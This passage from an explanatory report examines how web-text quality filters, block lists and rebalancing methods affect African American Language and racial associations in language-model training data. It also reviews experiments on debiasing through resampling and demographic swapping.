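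A block list then removed another 30 million pages for containing at least one listed word. The list was originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed, probably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

Other filters compare each page with a reference text such as Wikipedia. One method trains a small language model on the reference and measures how badly it predicts the page:

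$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $p$ is the probability the model gives each word given the earlier ones. The filter keeps pages with low perplexity. Yang measured a gap of 0.56 nats per token, which makes the perplexity of AAL 1.75 times that of Standard English. If a Wikipedia-trained filter had a similar gap, it could reject a page in AAL and accept the same page in Standard English.

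A more common method uses a classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer picks a high-quality collection, trains a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages, uses the classifier to score crawled pages and keeps the top few per cent. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the high-quality collection was Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted.

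Many newer filters start from a large language model's ratings. For the FineWeb-Edu corpus, Llama 3 rated pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, a small classifier was trained to imitate the ratings, and pages scoring at least 3 were kept. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) includes a version of the prompt, which gives one point for basic information on educational topics and another for concepts relevant to school curricula. A transcript of a family conversation about a wedding would score close to zero in any dialect.

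According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 9.7 per cent of the text collected for FineWeb since 2022 meets FineWeb-Edu's threshold for educational score. The filter removes a much larger proportion of African American Language (AAL) than of other text. Deas and colleagues estimate that AAL makes up 0.03 per cent of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's, a fall of more than thirtyfold. Style probably explains part of that fall. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its educational score enough to get it into the training data.

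Developers usually judge a filter by training a model on the text it keeps and testing that model on benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes building this test into the filter by choosing the classifier's examples of good text from samples that had produced clear gains in training. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, warns that FineWeb-Edu leans towards subjects that help on two popular benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. Gaperon's developers added a broader collection to compensate. Such benchmarks draw on academic exams and video captions, and Deas and colleagues think they are unlikely to contain AAL. A filter could therefore remove all the AAL from a corpus without lowering the model's benchmark scores.

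### Whose writing gets through

Block lists have the clearest effect on dialect. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list removed 42 per cent of documents classed as AAL and 32 per cent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of White-aligned ones. Deas and colleagues later counted 37 per cent for AAL. Much of the removed text was harmless. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list also includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using block lists at all.

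The same list has a different effect on text about racial groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2026) searched Common Crawl for people listed in the database Wikidata and sorted them by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans. The list removed 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men and 1.6 per cent of mentions of post-colonial men. For women, the figures were 4.2 and 3.0 per cent. A developer who checked only these mentions would conclude that the list slightly favoured post-colonial people.

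The scores that reference-based filters assign depend heavily on a text's subject and less clearly on race. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in score, and the school and area factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

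When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school to their analysis, the share of Black students had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that the filter treats Black writers equally, because the analysis held constant local wealth and education, which are linked to race in the United States, and nobody knows which students wrote the articles. School newspapers also contain little everyday dialect.

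The filter's scores depended much more on subject. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. In a set of English exams, essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74 out of 1, while essays on whether to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. The filter scored unreliable news outlets about as highly as reliable ones, and it ranked Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

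Lucy and colleagues found similar preferences when they ran ten filters on the websites whose "about" pages they had collected. Filters modelled on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites and low scores to many sites about homes. A classifier and a perplexity filter ranked subjects quite differently (a correlation of 0.38), even though both were based on Wikipedia.

Lucy and colleagues tested several filters that detect whether a page is in English. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with East Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages did mix languages, but names of people, products and places also led the filters to misclassify English pages. A developer trying to fill an Asian stratum could therefore lose usable English text before any quality filter runs.

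Deas and colleagues ran the broadest test on AAL, applying 16 language, toxicity and quality filters to text from RedPajama-v2. They compared documents that a dialect classifier scored at least 0.8 for AAL with an equal number that scored at least 0.8 for White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave higher average scores to White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little AAL.

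The count of 13 out of 16 probably overstates the bias against the dialect itself. Most of the C4 documents with such high AAL scores were not AAL, and some were lists of search terms, which a good filter should reject. The AAL documents were also shorter, and in the school newspapers the GPT-3 filter's score rose by 9 points for each doubling of length. A fairer test would give each filter the same content in both varieties.

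### What the AAL stratum would contain

If a developer upsampled the documents that the classifier labels as AAL, much of the extra text would not be everyday AAL by native speakers. The table gives a rough breakdown of 100 labelled documents in C4. It is based on the estimate that 42 of them have AAL features, and on the annotators' judgements that 51 per cent of such texts were unlikely to come from a native speaker and that 70 per cent of those did not seem to have a human author.

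| Type of document | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| No recognisable AAL features | 58 |
| AAL features, apparently no human author | 15 |
| AAL features, apparently a human who is not a native speaker | 6 |
| AAL features, plausibly a native speaker | 21 |

If text labelled AAL made up 13 per cent of the training mix, only about 2.7 per cent of the mix would be AAL that plausibly came from native speakers. This estimate is as uncertain as the 42 per cent figure it is based on. Deas and colleagues' examples of non-native text include a company telling customers to "ball out" by clicking a link.

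Some of the rest comes from song lyrics. About 12 per cent of C4's AAL documents shared a run of at least eight tokens with a database of hip hop lyrics, as did nearly 15 per cent in the version without the block list. Eight tokens is about six words, so some matches may be coincidence. But the search missed songs outside the database and lyrics with altered spelling, and Deas and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. They could classify the websites of only 5 per cent of the AAL documents, and most of those were entertainment sites.

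Lyrics are a poor guide to how someone might describe a rash or dispute a bill, although they are real writing, often by native speakers, and matter to many Black Americans.

The annotators also judged 28.9 per cent of C4's AAL texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 24.5 per cent stereotyping or harmful to AAL speakers. These two figures are much less reliable than the others. Deas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.75 for whether a text had AAL features, but 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping. Each pair of annotators had only about 14 texts in common for the last two questions. The instructions also deliberately left both terms loosely defined, so one annotator may have seen a harmful caricature where another saw an ordinary joke.

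It is unclear whether a developer should remove text just because a model should not write it. A model may need to understand a swear word that it never uses. Deas and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English, but those users might still want a chatbot to understand African American Language (AAL).

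### Looser filters, stricter filters and discarded text

Relaxing the filters would bring back legitimate text. Dropping C4's block list would restore about 166,000 documents labelled as AAL, along with about 9 million pages from the largely sexual clusters if the sample that Dodge and colleagues examined is typical. Deas and colleagues found higher rates of inappropriate and stereotyping text among the AAL documents in the version of C4 without the list, so the list does remove some of the text its users want to exclude. But it misses words that people censor with asterisks or spell differently.

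A developer could restore only the 166,000 documents and have people check them. Checking them would cost about $62,000 at the annotators' rate of pay, assuming a minute per document. This would be much better value than dropping the list for the whole corpus.

Human readers often disagree with filters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two word lists and two toxicity classifiers. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the test sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that the filters flagged. They would have kept, for example, a music writer's sentence about how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex.

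Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the 88.5 per cent is not an error rate for filters in general. The students' comments named racial objectification as a harm of keeping 32 sentences, and the loss of a group's representation as a harm of removing 37. The study measured gender and world region rather than race, so it does not show whether filters flag mentions of Black people too often.

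Relaxing a quality filter may admit less abuse than developers fear, because these filters are bad at catching it. In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, two such filters kept a larger share of toxic sentences than of sentences overall. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 90.5 per cent of toxic sentences and 85 per cent of all sentences, while the one based on pages popular on Reddit kept 69.3 per cent and 55 per cent. The greater risk in relaxing a filter is that it will admit more spam.

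The other way to raise a group's share is to discard text from everyone else, which removes subjects and facts from the training data. To make AAL 13 per cent of C4 without repeating anything, a developer would have to discard about 99.5 per cent of the other documents. Suppose a fact about a rare disease appears in 100 of them. If the developer discards documents at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the 100 remains. A fact in 1,000 documents would almost certainly remain, but in only about five of them.

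The discarded text would include most writing by and about Black people, because only text labelled as dialect would be exempt from the cut, not text in standard English. Milder cuts do much less damage. If a developer discarded half the other text at random, a fact that appears in ten documents would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of disappearing. But halving the rest of C4 would raise AAL's share only from 0.08 to 0.15 per cent.

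### Choosing the best documents within each group

A developer can keep a quality filter but apply it separately to each group. In an invented example, a corpus has 900 documents in standard English and 100 in AAL, with these scores:

| Filter score | Standard English | AAL |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 180 | 4 |
| 60 to 79 | 270 | 16 |
| 40 to 59 | 270 | 30 |
| Below 40 | 180 | 50 |

With one threshold of 60 for both groups, the developer keeps 450 documents in standard English and 20 in AAL, so AAL's share falls from 10 per cent to 4.3 per cent. If the developer instead keeps the highest-scoring 47 per cent of each group, the total is still 470, but 423 are in standard English and 47 in AAL, so AAL's share stays at 10 per cent. This replaces 27 standard English documents that scored 60 or a little more with 27 AAL documents that scored between 40 and 59.

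Whether this lowers quality depends on why the AAL documents scored badly. The table's numbers would result if the two groups' documents were equally good and the filter took 20 points off every AAL document for its dialect. In that case, the 27 new documents are as good as the ones they replaced. But if the filter is right and the new documents are lists of search terms, the developer has replaced 27 readable documents with junk. The developer can't tell which is true from the scores alone, so AAL speakers would have to read a sample of the documents that fall just below the common threshold.

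Developers of multilingual models have met the same problem. *propella-1* (2026) compared text in six European languages that had been crawled and cleaned in the same way, and found clear differences in content quality and in how commercial the text was. It recommends a separate threshold for each language, since a single one may be too strict for some and too lenient for others. It also suggests that the differences probably reflect what people publish in each language rather than a fault in the process. If so, separate thresholds would preserve each language's share but admit somewhat weaker text in some languages.

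Choosing within groups works only if there are enough documents to choose from. If the developer in the example wanted AAL to make up 20 per cent of the 470 documents, it would need 94 of the 100 available, including 44 that scored below 40, so the filter would remove only six. The developer could instead keep the best 47 and use each twice. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping only the top 10 per cent of the Arabic text meant repeating it ten times, and keeping the top 20 per cent meant repeating it five times. For C4, keeping only the better half of the AAL documents would double the upsampling factor needed for a 13 per cent share from 194 to 388, unless the developer cut the other text too.

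The developer also needs a suitable score for ranking documents within the group. An educational score would rank the most textbook-like AAL pages highest, and these may well contain the least AAL. A classifier that used recorded interviews with AAL speakers as its reference would match everyday speech better. Nobody appears to have tested one for this purpose, and it might select anything laid out like a transcript.

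## Why can equal counts leave racial stereotypes in place?

Equalising how often a corpus mentions two racial groups does not change what people wrote about either of them. If one in ten passages that mention a group contains a word about crime, one in ten still will after a developer doubles or halves the number of those passages. To weaken the link, the developer would have to choose passages by their content as well as by the group they mention.

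### Two definitions of bias

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the two problems formally. It covers captioned images and perceived gender, but the definitions apply just as well to text and race.

Representation bias is the largest gap between a group's share of the data and its target share:

$$\text{RB} = \max_k \left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\right|$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if an example belongs to group $k$ and 0 otherwise, so $\mathbb{E}[s_k]$ is the group's actual share. The target share is $\pi_k$.

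Association bias is about what a group appears with:

$$\text{AB} = \max_{k,r} \left|\mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0]\right|$$

The variable $y_r$ is 1 if the example has label $r$, such as an occupation or a word about crime. The formula compares the share of group $k$'s examples that have the label with the share of everyone else's examples that do, and takes the largest difference.

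### Equalising the counts

Suppose a corpus mentions group A 20,000 times and group B 100,000 times. Crime words appear with 10 per cent of mentions of A and 4 per cent of mentions of B. A developer who wants equal counts can either use every mention of A five times or discard four-fifths of the mentions of B.

| | Mentions of A | With crime words | Mentions of B | With crime words | RB (points) | AB (points) |
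|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | 100,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 33 | 6 |
| A used five times | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 100,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 0 | 6 |
| Most of B discarded | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | 20,000 | 800 (4%) | 0 | 6 |

Both methods remove the representation bias but leave the association bias at 6 points. Repeating every mention of group A multiplies its crime mentions and its total mentions by the same number, so the percentage of its mentions that involve crime stays the same.

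Equal counts do worsen one figure, group A's share of all crime mentions, which rises from a third in the original corpus to 71 per cent. A model completing a sentence about an unnamed burglar might therefore become more likely to choose group A. Equal counts would have the opposite effect if the group with the higher crime percentage were also mentioned more often.

With three or more groups, equal counts can lower the measured association bias even though no group's percentage has changed. If the corpus also mentions a group C 5,000 times, 8 per cent of them with crime words, equalising all three groups lowers the measure from 5.8 points to 5.0. This happens because the measure compares each group with all the others pooled, and equalising the counts changes the make-up of the pool. Anyone who reports such an improvement should also report each group's percentage.

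### What the sampling would have to depend on

The developer has to weight each mention by the combination of its group and content to remove both biases from the two-group corpus. The weights below give each group half of the mentions and keep the share of crime mentions at the corpus's overall 5 per cent.

| Type of mention | Original number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with crime words | 2,000 | 1.50 | 3,000 |
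| A, without | 18,000 | 3.17 | 57,000 |
| B, with crime words | 4,000 | 0.75 | 3,000 |
| B, without | 96,000 | 0.59 | 57,000 |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues express this as two conditions on the weights $q$, which must hold within small tolerances for every group and every label:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)] \approx 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)\,y_r] \approx 0$$

The first condition gives group $k$ its target share of the whole sample, and the second gives it the same share of the examples with label $r$. Weights that depend only on race can meet the first condition, but in this corpus they leave group A with 71 per cent of the crime mentions.

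Removing only the association requires discarding far less text than equalising the counts. If the developer discards 1,250 of the 2,000 crime mentions of A, crime mentions make up 4 per cent of each group's mentions, and the corpus loses about 1 per cent of its mentions. Equalising the counts by discarding text would remove 67 per cent of the mentions.

Labelling takes the most work, because the developer needs to know which group each passage mentions and which of the relevant labels apply to it. Eight census groups and 100 labels produce 800 association conditions, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' algorithm therefore penalises violations instead of forbidding them. They could meet their own conditions, which covered perceived gender and a set of occupations, while keeping 90 per cent of the examples.

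A stereotype can also survive through words that aren't on the list. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of a model that still associates pilots with men after the developer has removed that link from the data, because cockpits resemble machines and machines may appear with men elsewhere. In text, the name of a neighbourhood could connect a racial group with crime in the same way.

### What appears beside racial terms

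Counts from real corpora show both problems. An early example is the Pile, an open 825-gigabyte collection of English text from 2021. Because "black" and "white" often refer to colours, the useful counts are for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". Words that appeared disproportionately with the phrases for Black people included "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". The words around those phrases were also more negative, on average, than those around the phrases for White, Asian or Hispanic people.

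Counts of words that appear together do not show who did what. "Unarmed" probably comes from reports of police shootings, where it describes the victim. An article about a Black judge who sentenced a criminal would count as a link between Black people and crime, even though it contradicts the stereotype.

The largest count by race comes from captioned images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) detected about 200 million people in a web collection and used a classifier to label their perceived race. The classifier found no clear cue for more than half of them. White people made up about 28 per cent, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people.

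Girrbach and colleagues selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with the whole collection, the share of people perceived as Black in these images was 51 per cent higher, the share perceived as Middle Eastern was 206 per cent higher, and the share perceived as White was 22 per cent lower. Captions of images with Black people therefore contained crime words about 1.9 times as often as captions of images with White people (1.51 ÷ 0.78). For Middle Eastern people, the ratio is 3.9. Drawing equal numbers of images from each group would not change either ratio.

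The racial labels are uncertain, but a better classifier might not help much, because the two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (Cohen's kappa of 0.654) than the classifier agreed with them (0.638).

Passages that name a race may be only a small part of what matters in ordinary text. Hansen and colleagues searched RedPajama for 18 diseases and found Black people over-represented. They also found that only 8.2 per cent of disease mentions had a racial term within a window of 100 words, compared with 43 per cent that had a gender term. A developer who balanced the racial terms would therefore leave more than nine-tenths of the disease mentions unchanged.

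### How closely models follow the corpus

Models do not always reproduce these frequencies, so a developer cannot be sure what changing them will do. Hansen and colleagues compared the counts with patient cases that GPT-4 wrote for each disease and found that they matched only in part. Black people were slightly over-represented in text about hypertension but massively over-represented in GPT-4's cases. Hispanic people were under-represented in text about tuberculosis but over-represented in the cases.

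Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn strong associations from a small part of the text. It may also connect a group with a disease through a third subject, such as poverty, that their search did not cover. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4 learned from different text, since RedPajama was built to imitate another model's training data. GPT-4's post-training could also have changed the result.

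Several of the same researchers removed one of these uncertainties by testing models trained only on the Pile. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often terms for six racial and ethnic groups appeared near the names of 89 diseases. They then measured the probability the models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", using ten wordings. They report that differences in the corpus aligned with differences in these probabilities, whatever the model's size or design.

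Those preferences often disagreed with the actual rates of disease. The comparison is limited because only 15 of the 89 diseases had usable official U.S. statistics by race. The counts also include phrases such as "white blood cells", because the software that might have separated them was too slow for a corpus of this size.

The evidence that associations pass from data to models is stronger for gender than for race. Girrbach and colleagues compared the gender balance of images for more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", with the gender bias of models trained on the same or similar images. A straight-line fit accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the models' bias. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

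The clearest case of a model whose counts changed while its stereotypes partly remained also involves gender. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the gender associations of 220 occupations in the Dolma corpus with those in texts written by three versions of OLMo 7B, a model trained on that corpus. In the corpus, only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. The models wrote more than 3 million texts about people in these jobs. The base model, which had no post-training, mentioned women even less often than the corpus did.

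The fully post-trained version, OLMo 7B Instruct, instead over-represented women in most occupations, but the increase was very uneven. The table gives approximate shares of women among the gendered texts, calculated from Thaler and colleagues' published bias scores.

| Sector | Corpus (%) | Base model (%) | Instruct model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13 | 6 | 25 |
| Engineering and architecture | 19 | 12 | 70 |
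| Healthcare support | 50 | 48 | 85 |

The gap between construction and healthcare support grew from about 37 points in the corpus to about 60 in the Instruct model, although someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the model no longer underrepresents women. The stereotype disappeared for engineering, so post-training changed some associations much more than others. Thaler and colleagues did not resample the corpus, so their results do not show what rebalancing it would have done.

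Swapping one general web corpus for another seems to change a model's racial stereotypes only modestly. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), 25 models trained on different data mixes preferred the stereotyped sentence about race in 51 to 59 per cent of pairs on one standard test, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

### Balancing how text describes people

Counting crime words doesn't distinguish a Black judge from a Black suspect, so a better method would consider how a passage portrays the person. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM (2025) developed such a method in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* and applied it to Common Crawl text.

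The analysis began with 97 keywords for demographic groups, sorted into ten classes. Many of the words have other meanings, so the next step was word-sense disambiguation, which meant deciding whether "white", for example, referred to people or to paint. Agreement on these decisions was only about 0.59, where 1 would be perfect, so the later steps include a fair number of doubtful cases.

A classifier then judged the regard of each mention, meaning whether the text describes the person or group positively, neutrally or negatively. Regard differs from the mood of a passage. A sentence about the murder of a much-loved teacher is grim but describes the teacher positively. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.91 when every example counted equally and 0.82 when every category did. The lower second score suggests that the classifier makes more mistakes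 on the rarer categories.

More than 20 per cent of the mentions of "white" as a group had negative regard. Udagawa and colleagues reduced negative text to no more than 1 per cent of each group's mentions. The association between "white" and "supremacist" fell to 19 per cent of its former level, and the one between "arab" and "terrorist" fell to 46 per cent. Much of the remaining association between "arab" and "terrorist" presumably came from text that the classifier had rated as neutral, so an association can persist without any insulting description.

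This is sampling by group and content together, as the formal conditions require, but it covers only one label. It would not remove a flattering stereotype, and it could miss mixed ones. Törnberg found that Arab names raised models' ratings of people's cognitive abilities and lowered their ratings of social qualities. Text with both tendencies could have perfectly balanced regard. Udagawa and colleagues also did not train a model on the balanced text, so it is unknown whether that would produce a less biased model.

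### The loss of true reports

The main objection is that much negative text is true. The phrase "white supremacist" often appears in reports about attacks on Black, Jewish or Asian people. Cutting those reports makes the text about White people less negative, but also removes evidence of what happened to the victims. The regard classifier cannot distinguish accurate reports from slander. Udagawa and colleagues' examples include an apparently factual report of an assault that their method would make rarer.

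They reply that the method keeps neutral discussion, so a historian's account of segregation or an encyclopaedia article about a terrorist group could stay in the corpus if the classifier rated it neutral. They also argue for balancing negative text instead of deleting it all, so that the model still trains on some.

The reply is reasonable for well-known events, but a cap of 1 per cent is severe. If 20 of every 100 mentions are negative, a developer who meets the cap without adding text can keep only about one negative mention in 25. An attack with 10,000 negative reports in the corpus would still have about 400. If the developer discarded reports at random, a local attack with five such reports would have an 81 per cent chance of losing them all.

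A less severe cap could reduce the association bias just as well. The definition depends on the difference between groups, so the common level can be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, provided every group reaches it. With a cap of 5 per cent, the developer in this example would keep about one negative mention in five. The model would still train on a good deal of negative text, but no group would appear in more of it than another.

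Even equal percentages are sometimes the wrong target. Hansen and colleagues point out that women are much more likely than men to have lupus, and that knowing this can help a doctor. A corpus with no association bias for lupus would hide the difference. A model does harm when it exaggerates the difference and treats lupus as a disease that only women get, or when it mistakes the effects of poverty for an inborn racial trait. Someone would therefore have to decide which differences to keep for each label, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave open which associations are acceptable.

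## What have experiments with altered training data found?

Altering a model's training data can make it less biased on some tests, but the best evidence is about gender. The few studies that changed references to race found weak or contradictory effects. Nobody appears to have trained language models on corpora that differ only in their racial make-up.

### Balancing captioned images by gender

The largest experiment balanced perceived gender in the training data of models that match images with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 such models, each on a billion image-caption pairs from the web. In the balanced data, men and women appeared about equally often, overall and with each selected occupation.

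The algorithm goes through the pairs one at a time and keeps a record of every imbalance. If men have appeared too often with the word "pilot", for example, the next pair with a male pilot gets a lower weight. Once the weights settle, each pair's weight becomes its chance of staying in the training data.

The researchers split training into two stages to find out when balance matters. The balanced data came either first or last and made up either 10 or 90 per cent of the run. They trained some models on only one version of the data.

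The test for representation bias measured whether a model matched each of 8,000 images more closely to the word "man" or "woman". Few of the images showed people, so an unbiased model should have favored neither word on average. The result depended heavily on the data used last in training, even if that was only the final tenth. A developer could therefore correct much of this bias in a finished, unbalanced model with a short extra round of training.

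Association bias changed more slowly. It shifted gradually with how long a model trained on balanced data, and whether that training came early or late made little difference. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data from the start.

Researchers also tried to break indirect links between gender and occupation by balancing related words, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

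Most of the association bias remained even after full balancing. In a later test with a newer model design and better-filtered data, the researchers showed a model photographs of a man and a woman and asked which had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, balancing cut the gap between the sexes from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third.

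Balancing removed a disproportionate number of images with people. The models got better at classifying images, because the standard tests contain few people, but worse at matching images with captions, because more than 40 per cent of the images in one main test show people. With the newer design and filtered data, the loss disappeared, and the model put a correct caption in its top five 87.1 per cent of the time, compared with 86.0 per cent without balancing.

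These models do not write text, and gender is much easier to balance than race because it has two large categories here and appears in a great many captions. Some researchers also doubt that reweighting does much in very large models, because a model that can fit every training example perfectly will do so whatever the weights. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reply that web-scale models train on most examples only a few times and never fit them all perfectly. A model that trained on each African American Language (AAL) document 194 times might well fit those documents perfectly.

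### Swapping genders and races in text

Another approach is to rewrite the corpus instead of resampling it. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, swapped references to one demographic group for references to another, so that "women like shopping" might become "men like shopping". Resampling to meet a racial quota repeats or removes existing text about a group. Swapping puts the group into sentences written about someone else, so it can weaken an association that would remain even if every group were mentioned equally often.

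Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers to produce 98,583 rewritten passages, and used them to train a rewriting model. About 70 per cent of the rewrites changed gender and 15 per cent changed race. They then used the rewriting model to alter the training corpus of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in missing words. In each passage, the rewriting model changed one demographic word to a randomly chosen group, using six racial categories from the US census. They trained a model called FairBERTa on the altered corpus, which was the same size as the original.

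The experiments measured racial bias in two main ways. HolisticBias puts different group names into the same sentence templates and counts how often a model's scores differ significantly between two groups, so lower is better. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and 50 is supposed to mean no bias.

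| Test of racial bias | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias (%) | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (%) | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |

Racial bias fell by 3.5 points on HolisticBias with the smaller corpus and by 0.8 with the larger one. On CrowS-Pairs, it did not change with the smaller corpus and got worse with the larger one. Gender bias fell more on HolisticBias, from 36.1 to 19.9 with the smaller corpus, but only by about 5 points with the larger one. The weaker results with the larger corpus are discouraging for using the method at web scale, though that comparison is less controlled because a different team trained the original RoBERTa.

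FairBERTa did about as well as RoBERTa on ordinary language tasks, but the rewriting introduced factual errors. In one passage, it turned Queen Victoria into a King Victor who never existed. If it changed the race of the plaintiff in a segregation case, the passage would no longer make sense.

Four years later, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) repeated the experiment on a much smaller scale and added controls missing from earlier work. A BabyLM is a language model trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. The paper's BabyLM resembles the well-known model BERT, but took about 30 hours of processor time to train, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

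Their most useful experiment was about gender. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the corpus 59 per cent larger. As a control, they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly and harmed the model's language ability just as much. Repeating the gender-swap training with four different random seeds (the numbers that set a model's starting state and the order of its data) gave similar results.

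The placebo matters because better language models tend to score as more biased. The correlation between language ability and measured bias was 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models. An intervention can therefore lower a model's bias score just by making the model worse at language. A racial quota that forced a developer to discard half the corpus could have this effect.

Trhlik and colleagues also tested the effect of toxic text, using classifiers that flagged 3.39 per cent of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences reduced bias substantially and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less. When a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely instead, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because that model introduced its own biases. Toxicity filters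 also remove a good deal of harmless writing in AAL, so these results don't show that developers should filter web text more aggressively.

Only the final experiment changed race in the pre-training corpus. Trhlik and colleagues used Qian and colleagues' rewriting model to swap race and gender in the BabyLM corpus. Bias fell by more than it had with the gender-swapped copies, and performance improved a little. But the rewriting changed gender in 79.0 per cent of the passages and race in only 5.9 per cent, divided almost evenly among six racial groups. Because the bias score averaged two benchmarks that cover gender, race, religion and other attributes, the whole reduction in bias could have come from the gender changes.

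The imbalance reflects the fact that people use gendered words far more often than racial ones. In the BabyLM corpus, words for men and women make up about 3.1 per cent of the text, while words for Black, White and Asian people together make up 0.1 per cent. Trhlik and colleagues also gave three existing models extra training on Wikipedia text with gender or racial terms swapped, and again the gender swaps reduced overall bias more than the racial ones.

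BabyLMs may be a reasonable guide to how BERT behaves. When Trhlik and colleagues applied the same debiasing methods to both, performance and bias shifted in very similar ways. BabyLMs are a poorer guide to chatbots, which write whole answers and have trained on about 100,000 times as much text. Trhlik and colleagues say small models can only identify promising methods, which researchers must then test on large ones.

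### Comparing 25 training mixes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* comes closer to modern systems because it tested models that write text. It examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and found that bias appears early. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, most of the increase came in the first 7 per cent of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language skills. After that, the overall bias score changed little.

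The timing suggests that models learn stereotypes in the same way as they learn other word patterns. To check this, the researchers measured how strongly a group word $u$ and a describing word $v$ go together in the corpus, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

The fraction is how often the two words appear within 40 words of each other, divided by how often they would do so by chance. For each test item, the researchers compared the value for the stereotyped word with the value for its opposite. The models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly where the corpus linked it more closely to the group. This correlation was absent before training but had appeared by step 2,000, and it held after the researchers controlled for how common each word was. It does not show that changing the associations in a corpus changes the model, but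 it is what one would expect if that were true.

The researchers compared 25 models of the same size and design, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different mix of data. The mixes varied in their sources, quality filters and how much they drew from each of two large corpora, but none was stratified by race.

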